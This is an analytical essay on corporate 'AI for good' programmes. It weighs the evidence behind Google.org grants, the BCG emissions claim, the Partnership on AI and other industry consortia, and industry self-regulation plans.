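The Trevor Project, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, has one of the best-documented results. It won $1.5 million to build software that estimates a person's suicide risk from their messages, so that counsellors can answer the most urgent cases first. Google.org later raised its support to more than $2.7 million. In 2020 it also sent 26 Google employees to help for six months, 21 of them full-time. Engage for Good's *AI For Social Impact*, an award entry about the partnership, reports that high-risk contacts then waited 79% less time in the queue. In the last four months of 2020, the charity served more than three times as many of them as before.

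These figures probably reflect a real improvement, but they overstate what the software achieved. The number of people contacting the charity had risen by 75% in a year, so it would probably have served more high-risk people anyway. A priority queue also makes some people wait longer, and the figures cover only those who were moved forward. The project may have saved lives and also been good advertising. According to the entry, Google.org aimed, among other things, to demonstrate the power of AI to drive social change and to "showcase Google's unique impact".

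Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, won $2 million for tools that help fact checkers find the claims most worth checking. The tools work, and Full Fact has licensed them to fact checkers in other countries. Google kept funding the charity for years, and in 2024 provided more than £1 million of the charity's £2.9 million income, directly or through funds Google supported. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut the funding or let it lapse. According to *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* (Tobitt, 2026), the charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, and now probably publishes fewer fact checks. Full Fact owns the software and continues to develop it.

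Full Fact believes that Google and other large technology companies were influenced by a sense that they needed to please the US administration, which had grown more hostile to fact-checking. This is the charity's inference, not Google's explanation. The case shows the risk of relying on one company for a third of a budget. Google had received credit for supporting Full Fact in 2019, and the charity had to find the money for its tools when the company withdrew its support.

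New York University researchers won a grant to help the city's fire department respond faster to emergencies. NYU Marron Institute's *Constantine Kontokosta is a Google AI Impact awardee* says they would test their models in other cities if the models succeeded. The department began using a new ambulance system in January 2021, but engineers at Columbia University had designed it with the department's analysts. According to Columbia Engineering's *Optimizing FDNY Ambulance Response* (2021), Google.org provided core funding from January 2020, and the system cut about a minute from thousands of trips to hospital. It is unclear whether the NYU models went into service.

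Even the Columbia system did not solve the wider problem. The fire department's average response time to medical emergencies rose from about 10.4 minutes in 2015 to nearly 13.7 minutes in 2023, according to NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. The increase does not prove the system failed, because the system shortened the trip from the patient to the hospital, and response time normally covers only the wait before the ambulance arrives. But a press release about a minute saved can be accurate even when ambulances are taking three minutes longer to arrive.

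Crisis Text Line, a US helpline, won a Google grant to match people in crisis with counsellors more quickly. In 2022 critics objected that it had been sharing anonymised conversation data with Loris.ai, a company that makes software for customer service agents. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that one of the helpline's board members said they had been "wrong" to agree to the arrangement. The helpline ended it, and Trujillo (2025), replying on the helpline's behalf, wrote that it had made no money from the sharing. Google's grant paid for different work, but Google had chosen its winners partly for their responsible practices, and its review did not guarantee that an organisation would handle all its data in a way its users would accept.

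Some smaller grantees have also reported success. Gringgo, an Indonesian recycling foundation, received $500,000. It later told MIT Solve, a competition for social projects, that waste collectors in earlier deployments had earned about $256 more a month. SkillLab, a Dutch company that helps refugees describe their skills to employers, says it now operates in more than 30 countries. Both organisations have an interest in attracting funders or customers, and neither account separates the effect of AI from other factors.

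### The ethics council and the weapons pledge

Google also tried to set up outside scrutiny of its principles. On 26 March 2019, while reviewers were finishing their work on the Challenge, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). The council's eight unpaid members would meet four times a year to advise on difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's developers would be free to ignore their advice.

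The council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to the appointment of a drone company's chief executive. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

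Critics often cite ATEAC as an example of ethics washing, but the quarrel over its membership is weak evidence for that, because a company that only wanted a council for show would probably have chosen less controversial people. The council's rules are better evidence, because they would have let Google release a face-matching product even if all eight members had agreed it was unsafe. The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have taken its advice.

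The promise about weapons lasted much longer, until February 2025, when Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that would, among other things, support national security. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI work.

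The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, and they commit Google to AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. For weapons, this weighing of benefits against risks replaced a prohibition. An engineer who objected to a targeting system in 2026 could no longer point to a sentence that seemed to forbid it, as one could have in 2019, and would have to persuade managers that the risks were too great. Managers who favoured the contract could reply that the system protected soldiers.

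Google may have meant its promise in 2018, and it published the later change, so it did not necessarily deceive anyone. But the promise had helped to end a public controversy, and Google could withdraw it without outside approval. If Congress had written the same promise into law, Google would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### Larger grants and requests to governments

Google.org has become a much larger funder of AI since the first Challenge. It awarded $25 million to 15 AI projects that support the United Nations' development goals, according to Devex's *Google awards $25M for AI projects to achieve global development goals*. In 2025 Google announced $30 million for charities and public bodies working with generative AI. Another $36 million goes to scientific research. A $75 million fund described in *Our focus areas* is meant to teach AI skills to more than a million Americans.

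Two other programmes are closer to government. In February 2026, Google.org launched a $30 million competition, which it describes in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*. The 15 recipients work with public authorities. One is helping health workers in India find clusters of tuberculosis, and another is helping prosecutors in the Mexican state of Oaxaca draft cases. The other programme, the Digital Futures Fund, pays think tanks and universities to study AI and policy. In *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, Johnson (2026) announced another $15 million for the fund, which brought the total since 2023 to more than $35 million.

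These six programmes total more than $230 million, over nine times the budget of the original Challenge. Google.org has also become more willing to let outsiders check results. IDinsight, a research organisation, has been studying how well some of Google.org's later AI grants work, in a phase due to run until October 2026. The study should produce better evidence than award entries do, although IDinsight worked closely with Google.org and the grantees to design it.

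The projects have also appeared in Google's advice to governments. Google's 2019 report on the Challenge describes the grantees' work on vaccines, landslides and suicide prevention, and also tells policymakers how they could help such projects. Several of the requests would have helped Google too:

| Google's request to policymakers | Possible benefit to a charity | Possible benefit to Google |
|---|---|---|
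| Subsidise AI infrastructure in regions that lack it, for example through cheaper electricity and faster tax write-offs for equipment | Cheaper computing nearby | Cheaper data centres |
| Make rules on where organisations must store data more flexible | Access to foreign cloud services | Cloud sales without a data centre in every country |
| Publish more government data | Material for training its software | Material for its own research and products |
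| Pay for training in AI skills | Staff it can afford to hire | More engineers to recruit and more potential customers |

The overlap does not make the requests wrong. A clinic in a country with no large data centre may need to store its records abroad to use modern software, though its patients may have good reason to want those records kept under local law. IBM had included a similar request in its ethical principles.

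Google asked for less on the risks of AI. It recommended "constructive governance frameworks", ethics training for publicly funded researchers, and government encouragement for industry to share good practice and adopt codes of conduct. It also wanted governments to become "a role model for responsibly embracing AI". The 2026 competition funds that kind of adoption. It gives officials direct experience of what AI can do, which may make them better judges of it, but only on projects that Google.org selected and Google's engineers help to make work. Most of these officials run health programmes or roads and have no say over AI law.

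The Digital Futures Fund is more directly connected to legislation, because its recipients include the Center for Strategic and International Studies and American Compass, two Washington think tanks that try to influence policy. Johnson describes the fund as support for "independent thinkers" and lists AI governance among its subjects, so grantees can study risks as well as benefits. They could conclude, for example, that data centres should pay more for their electricity. But Google.org chose the themes they work on, which include the infrastructure and energy needed for "AI leadership" and the policies that would "maximize workforce opportunity".

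## Do the benefits that firms advertise stand up?

Some of the benefits that firms advertise have excellent evidence behind them, and others have almost none. Nobody keeps a register of what companies have promised and what happened afterwards, so nobody knows what share of the benefits has been tested, though several researchers have made partial counts.

Claims that a system is accurate, that people use it, and that it makes them better off need separate tests, because each can be true without the next. Hospitals paid for Watson for Oncology, and its recommendations often matched their doctors', but nobody had shown that patients did better.

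### Projects that stopped before anyone used them

For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government agencies who had worked with outside AI teams on 14 projects for social good. Only two of the projects reached deployment.

Short-term funding was a large part of the reason some charities never got to use the AI tools developed for them. One organisation proposed several ideas when it applied to a technology company for a grant. The company chose a language model for analysing policy documents, which was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student research team, which published a paper about the model, but the organisation never got to use the model. Another group took about a thousand grass measurements by hand to train software to assess grassland from satellite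 data. Technical support ended after a year, and the software never went into use. Researchers in such partnerships often still got a publication, so they could benefit from a project that failed the charity.

The two organisations that got a working product had started their projects themselves to meet a specific need. One, which had insisted on training for its own staff, now has a chatbot that answers farmers' questions. The other has a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The platform runs on linear regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI.

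The sample is small, and some of the projects were still running. Lin and colleagues found 50 organisations through English-language websites and reports and wrote to them, and 14 replied. The search method favours projects with good publicity and more money, so the true deployment rate may be even lower. But most of the partners were universities, so the result may not apply to better-funded corporate programmes such as Google's AI Impact Challenge.

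A larger count, in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The paper surveyed 112 papers on AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with some independence) for social good, and only 28 reported any real-world use or even a small-scale test. The survey will have missed tests that appear only in the body of a paper, because two language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, with a partial check by a person. It also covered researchers' proposals, not companies' advertisements.

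### Who checks the systems that people do use

An AI system in daily use may still do little good, and outsiders seldom check. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of working AI systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. About a dozen institutions provide most of the money dedicated to AI in international development, about $350–600 million a year. As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

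Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would gain from a rule requiring them. They also produced much of the record they count. But one of their cases is a good example of what an audit can add to a headline figure.

Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for scoring the risk to 3.9 million children. The system scored 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking. Given one child whom the authorities later separated from their family and one whom they did not, it would rate the first as higher risk 94% of the time. But caseworkers see a list of alerts, and at the risk level that triggered an alert, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated. A caseworker who had heard only the first figure might well set aside a child the system had not flagged. Eticas delivered its findings in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned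 the audit never released them.

Funders have begun to pay for better evidence. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, says there is "very little rigorous evidence" on where AI improves outcomes. It is now funding trials, with Google.org among its backers and Amazon's cloud business as a collaborator, according to MIT News. The collaboration with Google.org is worth $7.5 million, according to J-PAL (2025). In health, Wellcome and the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations have put up $60 million to evaluate AI tools in poorer countries. IDinsight hopes to evaluate the impact of selected projects funded by Google.org's later grants.

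These commitments are some evidence that funders care whether the projects work, but they are voluntary, and a funder can leave out projects it has doubts about. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want grant agreements to require an independent evaluation and its publication, so that both are settled before anyone knows the results. They also recommend independent evaluation for partnerships like the $200 million one that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026.

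### Where "5 to 10% of global emissions" came from

For years, companies have repeated the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10%.

The number comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that sells AI projects to companies. In the 2021 article *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI could reduce emissions by that much. They then applied the percentages to the world's emissions, about 53 billion tonnes a year, and got 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". They did not say how many clients they meant or how they had measured the reductions.

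Both clients described in the article fell short of the range. A steelmaker had cut its emissions by 3%. BCG said this was because the company was already fairly efficient and had taken only some of the possible measures, and BCG expected larger cuts from the rest of the industry. A "major European oil and gas company" had cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Those figures imply a starting point of only about 360,000 tonnes a year, so the percentage probably covers just one part of the business.

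Even if typical clients did cut their emissions by 5 to 10%, it would be doubtful to apply that figure to the whole world. Companies that hire consultants to reduce their emissions are unlikely to be average, and a large part of global emissions comes from sources that a factory control system can't reduce, such as cattle, home boilers and cleared forest. When BCG repeated the estimate in 2022, it noted that its use of "AI" included advanced analytics, so some of the savings may have come from fairly ordinary data analysis.

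In November 2023 the number appeared in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), a report that, according to BCG, Google had commissioned and co-written. The report cited the 2021 article for the figure but added a 2030 deadline that the article had not attached to it. It also cited a lower estimate, from Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, of 4% from four sectors of the economy. Google's announcement, *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023), led with the higher range and said the new report "shows" this potential, although the report had taken the range from the 2021 article.

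The claim soon reached policymakers. BCG's global chair used it in *Fortune* to argue for policies that would help AI spread (BCG, *AI Could Be Humanity’s Last Chance to Meet Climate Goals*, 2023). Google then repeated it in its recommendations for the European Union, *The AI Opportunity for Europe’s Climate Goals* (2025). Google attributed the 5 to 10% to "studies", but its link leads to the 2021 article. Kroeber-Riel changed "studies estimate" to "studies show" in the accompanying announcement, *The AI opportunity for Europe’s climate goals* (2025).

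Google asked the EU for better grid planning to create "a favourable environment for data centre development", more public data and more training in AI skills. It also proposed measures that would expose the industry's own footprint, such as common standards for measuring how much energy AI models use. But an official would have read the request for data centres alongside a claimed climate benefit that had very little evidence to support it.

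The heise online news report *Climate neutrality in the EU* made the claim stronger still by saying that, according to Google, *generative* AI could deliver the reduction. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, as chatbots do. Google had mentioned generative AI in the same sentence as the reduction, but for its effect on economic growth.

### What an audit of climate claims found

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced the number back to BCG and also checked other climate claims. He chose eight prominent sources: two chapters of an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, an academic article, Google's environmental report and four publications by Microsoft or its staff. He collected their 154 written claims that AI reduces emissions and recorded what kind of AI each claim was about and what evidence it cited.

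About 26% of the claims cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited other material such as news articles, and 36% cited nothing. Only four claims, or 3%, concerned general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT. Joshi classified the other 150 as "traditional" AI, which includes software that predicts the wind or recognises objects in satellite images.

One of Joshi's examples is a Google tool that maps the solar potential of roofs. Google reported that the tool had helped its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes were the entire saving from the solar panels. Many of the customers might have bought panels anyway, so to find the tool's contribution, Google would need to know how many would not have bought them without it.

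The audit has weaknesses. Common Dreams' *Big Tech's 'AI Climate Hoax'* reports that environmental groups commissioned it. Joshi's "traditional" category includes narrow generative systems and claims too vague to classify, so 97% overstates how many claims were clearly about older kinds of AI. A claim without a citation may be true, and counting claims gives a trivial one the same weight as one about cutting a million tonnes of emissions. Common Dreams called 74% of the industry's claims "unproven" in its headline, but Joshi found only that 74% cited no published academic research.

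More importantly, Joshi left out the mathematical models that some of his sources used to estimate AI's overall effect. The IEA concluded from its modelling that savings could far outweigh the emissions from data centres if conditions allow AI to be widely used in the energy sector. BusinessGreen's *'An unprecedented opportunity'* reports estimated savings of up to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. Such models may be too optimistic, but an audit that excluded them cannot justify Joshi's conclusion that the case for a net benefit is "utterly implausible". His audit is still a good reason to ask companies for much better evidence.

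Google responded that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Microsoft declined to comment.

### Setting the savings against the energy

Joshi recounts that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that the IEA expects their consumption to double by 2030. AI accounted for perhaps 15% of data centres' demand and a larger share of its growth, though the IEA calls the 15% estimate highly uncertain. In scenarios for 2030 by Schneider Electric, an energy equipment company, generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI.

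Joshi cites an estimate that AI caused between 33 and 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. The higher figure is only about 0.15% of global emissions, so AI could still help the climate on balance even if the 5 to 10% claim is greatly exaggerated, at least at 2025 levels of use.

But even if AI as a whole had a net benefit, that would be a poor argument for building data centres for chatbots. A grid operator can forecast wind power with a small model whether or not anyone builds a larger language model. David Rolnick, who led a well-known 2019 survey of climate uses for machine learning, has complained about companies that present helpful AI and energy-hungry AI together. "We can have the former without the latter," he wrote. The best reply is that general-purpose models may speed up research into batteries or new materials. That may well prove right, and Joshi's sources,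 from 2023 to 2025, are too old to settle it. A company that relies on this argument should offer evidence about such research, because wind forecasts from small models don't support it.

The companies' own emissions have mostly risen. Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports that Google's emissions have increased by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. Brandt (2026) reported in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google cut its operational emissions by 2% in 2025. Google concedes that "success is not guaranteed" in making AI good for the planet overall.

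### Microsoft's programmes

Microsoft launched AI for Earth in 2017 and committed $50 million to it over five years. The programme gave environmental researchers cloud computing credits and technical help. In 2018 the company added $25 million for AI that helps disabled people and $40 million for humanitarian work, under the broader name AI for Good.

One of the best-known results is MegaDetector, free software that finds animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Moving grass often triggers these cameras, and ecologists can spend weeks sorting through empty pictures. The benefit is modest but easy to check, because an ecologist can run the software on a few hundred photographs and count the animals it misses.

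Microsoft has also sold AI for increasing oil production. In February 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's technology could help it raise production in the Permian Basin, a US oilfield, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. An assessment of how Microsoft's AI affects the climate would have to include such uses along with the beneficial ones.

Microsoft's later claims for generative AI are weaker than its claims for wildlife software. All four claims about generative AI in Joshi's audit came from a sustainability "playbook" that the company published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster. That speed helps an oil company's programmers as much as it helps people writing climate software.

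### Benefits with strong evidence

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest that tests predictions against structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot fit their software to the answers. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. Elsayed-Ali, who criticises the companies' emissions, still credits AlphaFold with revolutionising the understanding of proteins. But knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug, and the contest did not test whether any patient benefited.

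Google's flood forecasts have also done well in testing. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's model with a leading global system and found that its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as the other system's same-day ones. Most of the researchers worked for Google, but they published the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. In 2023 Matias and Brandt reported that Google's forecasts covered 460 million people, up to seven days ahead. It is less clear how much the warnings help, since people need to receive them and have somewhere to go. MIT's *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* lists this among the questions that the new trials should answer.

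Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends partly on which drivers count as comparable, but the gap is large. The cars have still had specific faults, and in 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after some of them had hit gates and chains.

In each case, the evidence supports claims about only one system. AlphaFold's score is no reason to trust a chatbot's medical advice, and Waymo's record is not evidence of how well software screens job applicants. Branding can mislead even when every fact in it is true, if it presents these successes as achievements of "AI" and the audience trusts untested products as a result.

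### Should anyone keep the label?

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, would drop the phrase "AI for good". In *AI for Good*, Birhane (2026) argues that hunger and violence against women are political problems, which need political will and negotiation more than software. AI systems learn from data that reflect existing inequality, she adds, so using them to fix inequality is like "building a palace with rotting wood". She also accuses Microsoft and Google of supporting war and environmental destruction while promoting their good works, and thinks the label helps them deflect criticism. Small community groups that build useful technology seldom use the phrase and get little of the credit.

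Her point about politics is right about hunger as a whole, but it doesn't rule out every project. A flood forecast cannot make a government build shelters, but it can give people five more days to leave. Some of her other charges concern what companies do elsewhere, which is a reason to distrust their publicity but not to think a particular forecast is wrong.

The best defence of the "AI for good" label is that it sets a standard. A company that uses it invites people to ask what good its project did, and the label helps charities, researchers and funders find one another. J-PAL uses "AI for social good" in this way, while warning that laptops in classrooms and clean cookstoves also began with great promise and often disappointed. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Michael Hou of J-PAL argue that rigorous evaluations can shape the direction AI takes.

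Birhane also wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefits, so she and J-PAL agree on the most important point. Dropping the label would not produce that evidence, and funders can ask for it while firms still use the label. This defence of the label is weak for now because so few funders insist on evidence. Until they do, it would be more honest for firms to name the specific product. A company that advertised "flood forecasting" would earn credit for its forecasts without suggesting anything about the rest of its AI.

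## What have industry consortia and global summits done to the debate?

Companies have also promoted beneficial AI together. Since 2016 they have founded several industry consortia, standing bodies in which firms agree on practices or take joint public positions, and they have sponsored and spoken at international summits. Charities, universities and governments take part in many of these, so the message about AI's benefits carries their names as well as the companies'. Critics think these outside groups lend their reputations and get little in return.

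### A partnership "to benefit people and society"

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, now usually called the Partnership on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's London AI company DeepMind, helped set it up. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), he began with AI's potential for "transformative, positive impact". He added that AI would fulfil this potential only with public engagement and ethical discussion, and he wanted the Partnership to discuss AI's challenges as well as its benefits.

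The companies said they would advance public understanding of AI and recommend good practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Amazon's representative also hoped to "improve customer trust". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the project was at least partly meant to defuse public concern. He considered some fears rational, such as losing jobs, and others irrational or premature, such as robots ruling the earth. This was a reporter's interpretation, but it fits Amazon's hope of improving trust.

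The founders of the Partnership on AI planned a board of ten, half from the companies. Apple joined in 2017, along with six directors from nonprofit organisations, and the bylaws now require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. Member companies make a yearly donation, while nonprofits pay nothing. In 2025 companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

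The Partnership has rules to limit donors' influence on its research. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that "primary" corporate funding is for general support, so donors cannot tie it to a particular project. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide what any project concludes. Under these rules, Microsoft could not use its main donation to commission a favourable paper on facial recognition. But it could still stop donating, and staff who depend on companies for half their budget have a reason to avoid upsetting them. The restriction on project funding also covers only "primary" funding, which leaves room for other arrangements. In March 2025 the Partnership announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts.

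The Partnership regularly discusses AI's harms, and its publications are not mainly advertisements for the technology. In 2025 they dealt with deepfakes, discrimination, the treatment of workers and companies' failure to disclose risks. The Partnership also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If it has tilted the debate, it has probably done so through the remedies it recommends and the subjects it avoids, rather than by ignoring harm.

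### Did the nonprofit members have any power?

A dispute over bail in California tested how much influence the nonprofit members had. In 2018 the state passed Senate Bill 10, which abolished cash bail and expanded the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. That November, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California, which had to address bias in the software. The staff saw "room to impact this legislation", according to *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership.

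The companies had said in 2016 that the Partnership did not intend to lobby. A letter to a judicial council may fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, but the staff were clearly trying to influence how the law would work.

The researcher and several colleagues thought that courts should not adopt these scores, and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. One colleague wrote that membership by MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) "ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology companies with tobacco companies, presents this as the nonprofit members' conclusion, but it came from one person's message. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, did make a similar complaint to a hedge fund manager, writing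 that "they water down stuff we try to say" against such software.

The final text was stronger than the draft. In April 2019 the Partnership published a report on the "serious shortcomings" of this software (Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019)). It recommended that courts not detain anyone based on the software alone, without a timely individual hearing, but accepted that they might reasonably use it to release more people automatically. The objectors had therefore influenced the wording, but they did not get the outright opposition they wanted.

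The Intercept article called this a "meek concession" and argued that it was easy to make because none of the large companies in the Partnership sold bail software. That is a fair point, and facial recognition was a harder test because several of them did sell it. The bail statement had little chance to matter because California's voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum.

Some of the people who built the Partnership may have shared the critics' disappointment. The Intercept's author reports attending a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and both said they had started with nobler intentions. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so this is one side's account. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove companies intend to influence academics, but argue that the money distorts research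 whatever the companies intend.

### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and had not seen the Partnership get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that groups like itself had an "increasingly smaller role" there.

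Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership about policy. It wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership would not adopt this position. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that some members, including the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported bans, while two others, Amazon and Microsoft, were well-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

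Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that the organization decided case by case where it could have the most impact. It did advocate special visas for AI researchers, which would help both companies and universities recruit. Such a body can more easily campaign for something all its members want than for something that would reduce some members' sales. Its caution on facial recognition helped companies selling the technology, because without new laws they could carry on as before.

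Lyons also said that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As a sign of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She thought the Partnership's work on fairness had changed how some companies handled the issue internally, but she would not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

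Access Now was probably not the only rights group to leave. VentureBeat listed Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them appears among the partners in the annual report for 2025, although the ACLU does. The three may have left over policy or because membership took up too much staff time.

### What insiders thought of the deepfake work

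In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) studied two of the Partnership's projects on synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. One was the deepfake contest, which Facebook ran. The other was a voluntary framework for companies that create or distribute synthetic media, with advice on consent, labelling and harmful uses. Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from participating organisations, seven of them from industry, and ten policymakers who had not taken part.

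The interviewees saw some value in the work. A body like the Partnership can write guidance faster than a legislature, and several people thought this helped lawmakers later. One civil society participant said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but still had "just enough distance" from the company to be useful. But many interviewees insisted that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation. One policymaker called voluntary commitments "all bogus", and an industry participant who had worked on them said they did not motivate "action of any kind".

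Leibowicz works full time for the Partnership and led both projects. She discloses this, and says she did the research in her own time and without editorial oversight. Her interviewees may still have been polite about her employer, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise. Most of the interviewees from participating organisations also believed in this kind of work enough to join it.

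The study did not measure whether companies changed their conduct. A researcher could test this by counting how often TikTok labelled AI-generated videos before and after it adopted the framework, and comparing the change with that on a platform that had not adopted it. The framework's 18 supporters have submitted case studies, but companies describing their own compliance are unlikely to choose examples that make them look bad.

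### One word, two opposed policies

Two consortia founded in 2023 took different views of what makes AI beneficial. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum, which focuses on the safety of the most capable models. IBM and Meta led the AI Alliance, which promotes AI that anyone can download and adapt.

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A few companies able to build or deploy the most capable models at scale | More than 50 companies, universities and research bodies at its launch |
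| Stated purpose | Research and good practice on AI safety and security | Open development of AI that is also safe and responsible |
| Policy work | Says that it does not lobby | Aimed from the start to inform policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation" |

The Frontier Model Forum chooses not to lobby, although its status as a trade association under US tax law would allow it to. Its members lobby separately. To join, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. This condition is unusual for a trade association, and it suggests that the industry does not always want the public to forget about danger. It also suits companies that market themselves as careful.

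The Alliance adopted "precision regulation" from IBM. IBM argued for that approach at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead proposed licences for developers of the most capable models. Licences would have been a heavy burden on anyone releasing an open model, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

Each side said its policy would serve humanity. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and supporters of open models argue that openness prevents a few companies from keeping the benefits. OpenAI, IBM and Meta are all partners in the Partnership on AI, and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024 while remaining in the AI Alliance. A legislator can therefore infer very little about which law a company wants from its promise to make AI beneficial. Companies also have not consistently used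 this branding to push for weaker regulation. Critics of licensing feared that strict rules would keep out smaller rivals, which is the older kind of regulatory capture.

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on another body, which would set safety standards "without government oversight" and might launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

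Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US securities brokers. The comparison makes the plan sound stricter than it is. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Companies would not be required to join an AI body without government oversight, so one that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The idea of copying FINRA is older than this plan. The hedge fund manager who received Ito's complaint about the Partnership had just suggested a similar body for search and social media companies. Ito answered that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups and that he had concerns about self-regulation.

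The White House has also accepted a voluntary approach. In October 2026 it released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some of the leading AI companies. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) describes this in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation and mostly welcomes it.

### The United Nations' AI for Good summit

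The phrase "AI for good" owes some of its authority to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In June 2017 the ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity that runs prize competitions. IBM was then sponsoring XPRIZE's $5 million contest for uses of AI against major social problems. The summit became a regular event where companies, UN agencies and researchers show how AI might help with health, hunger or disasters.

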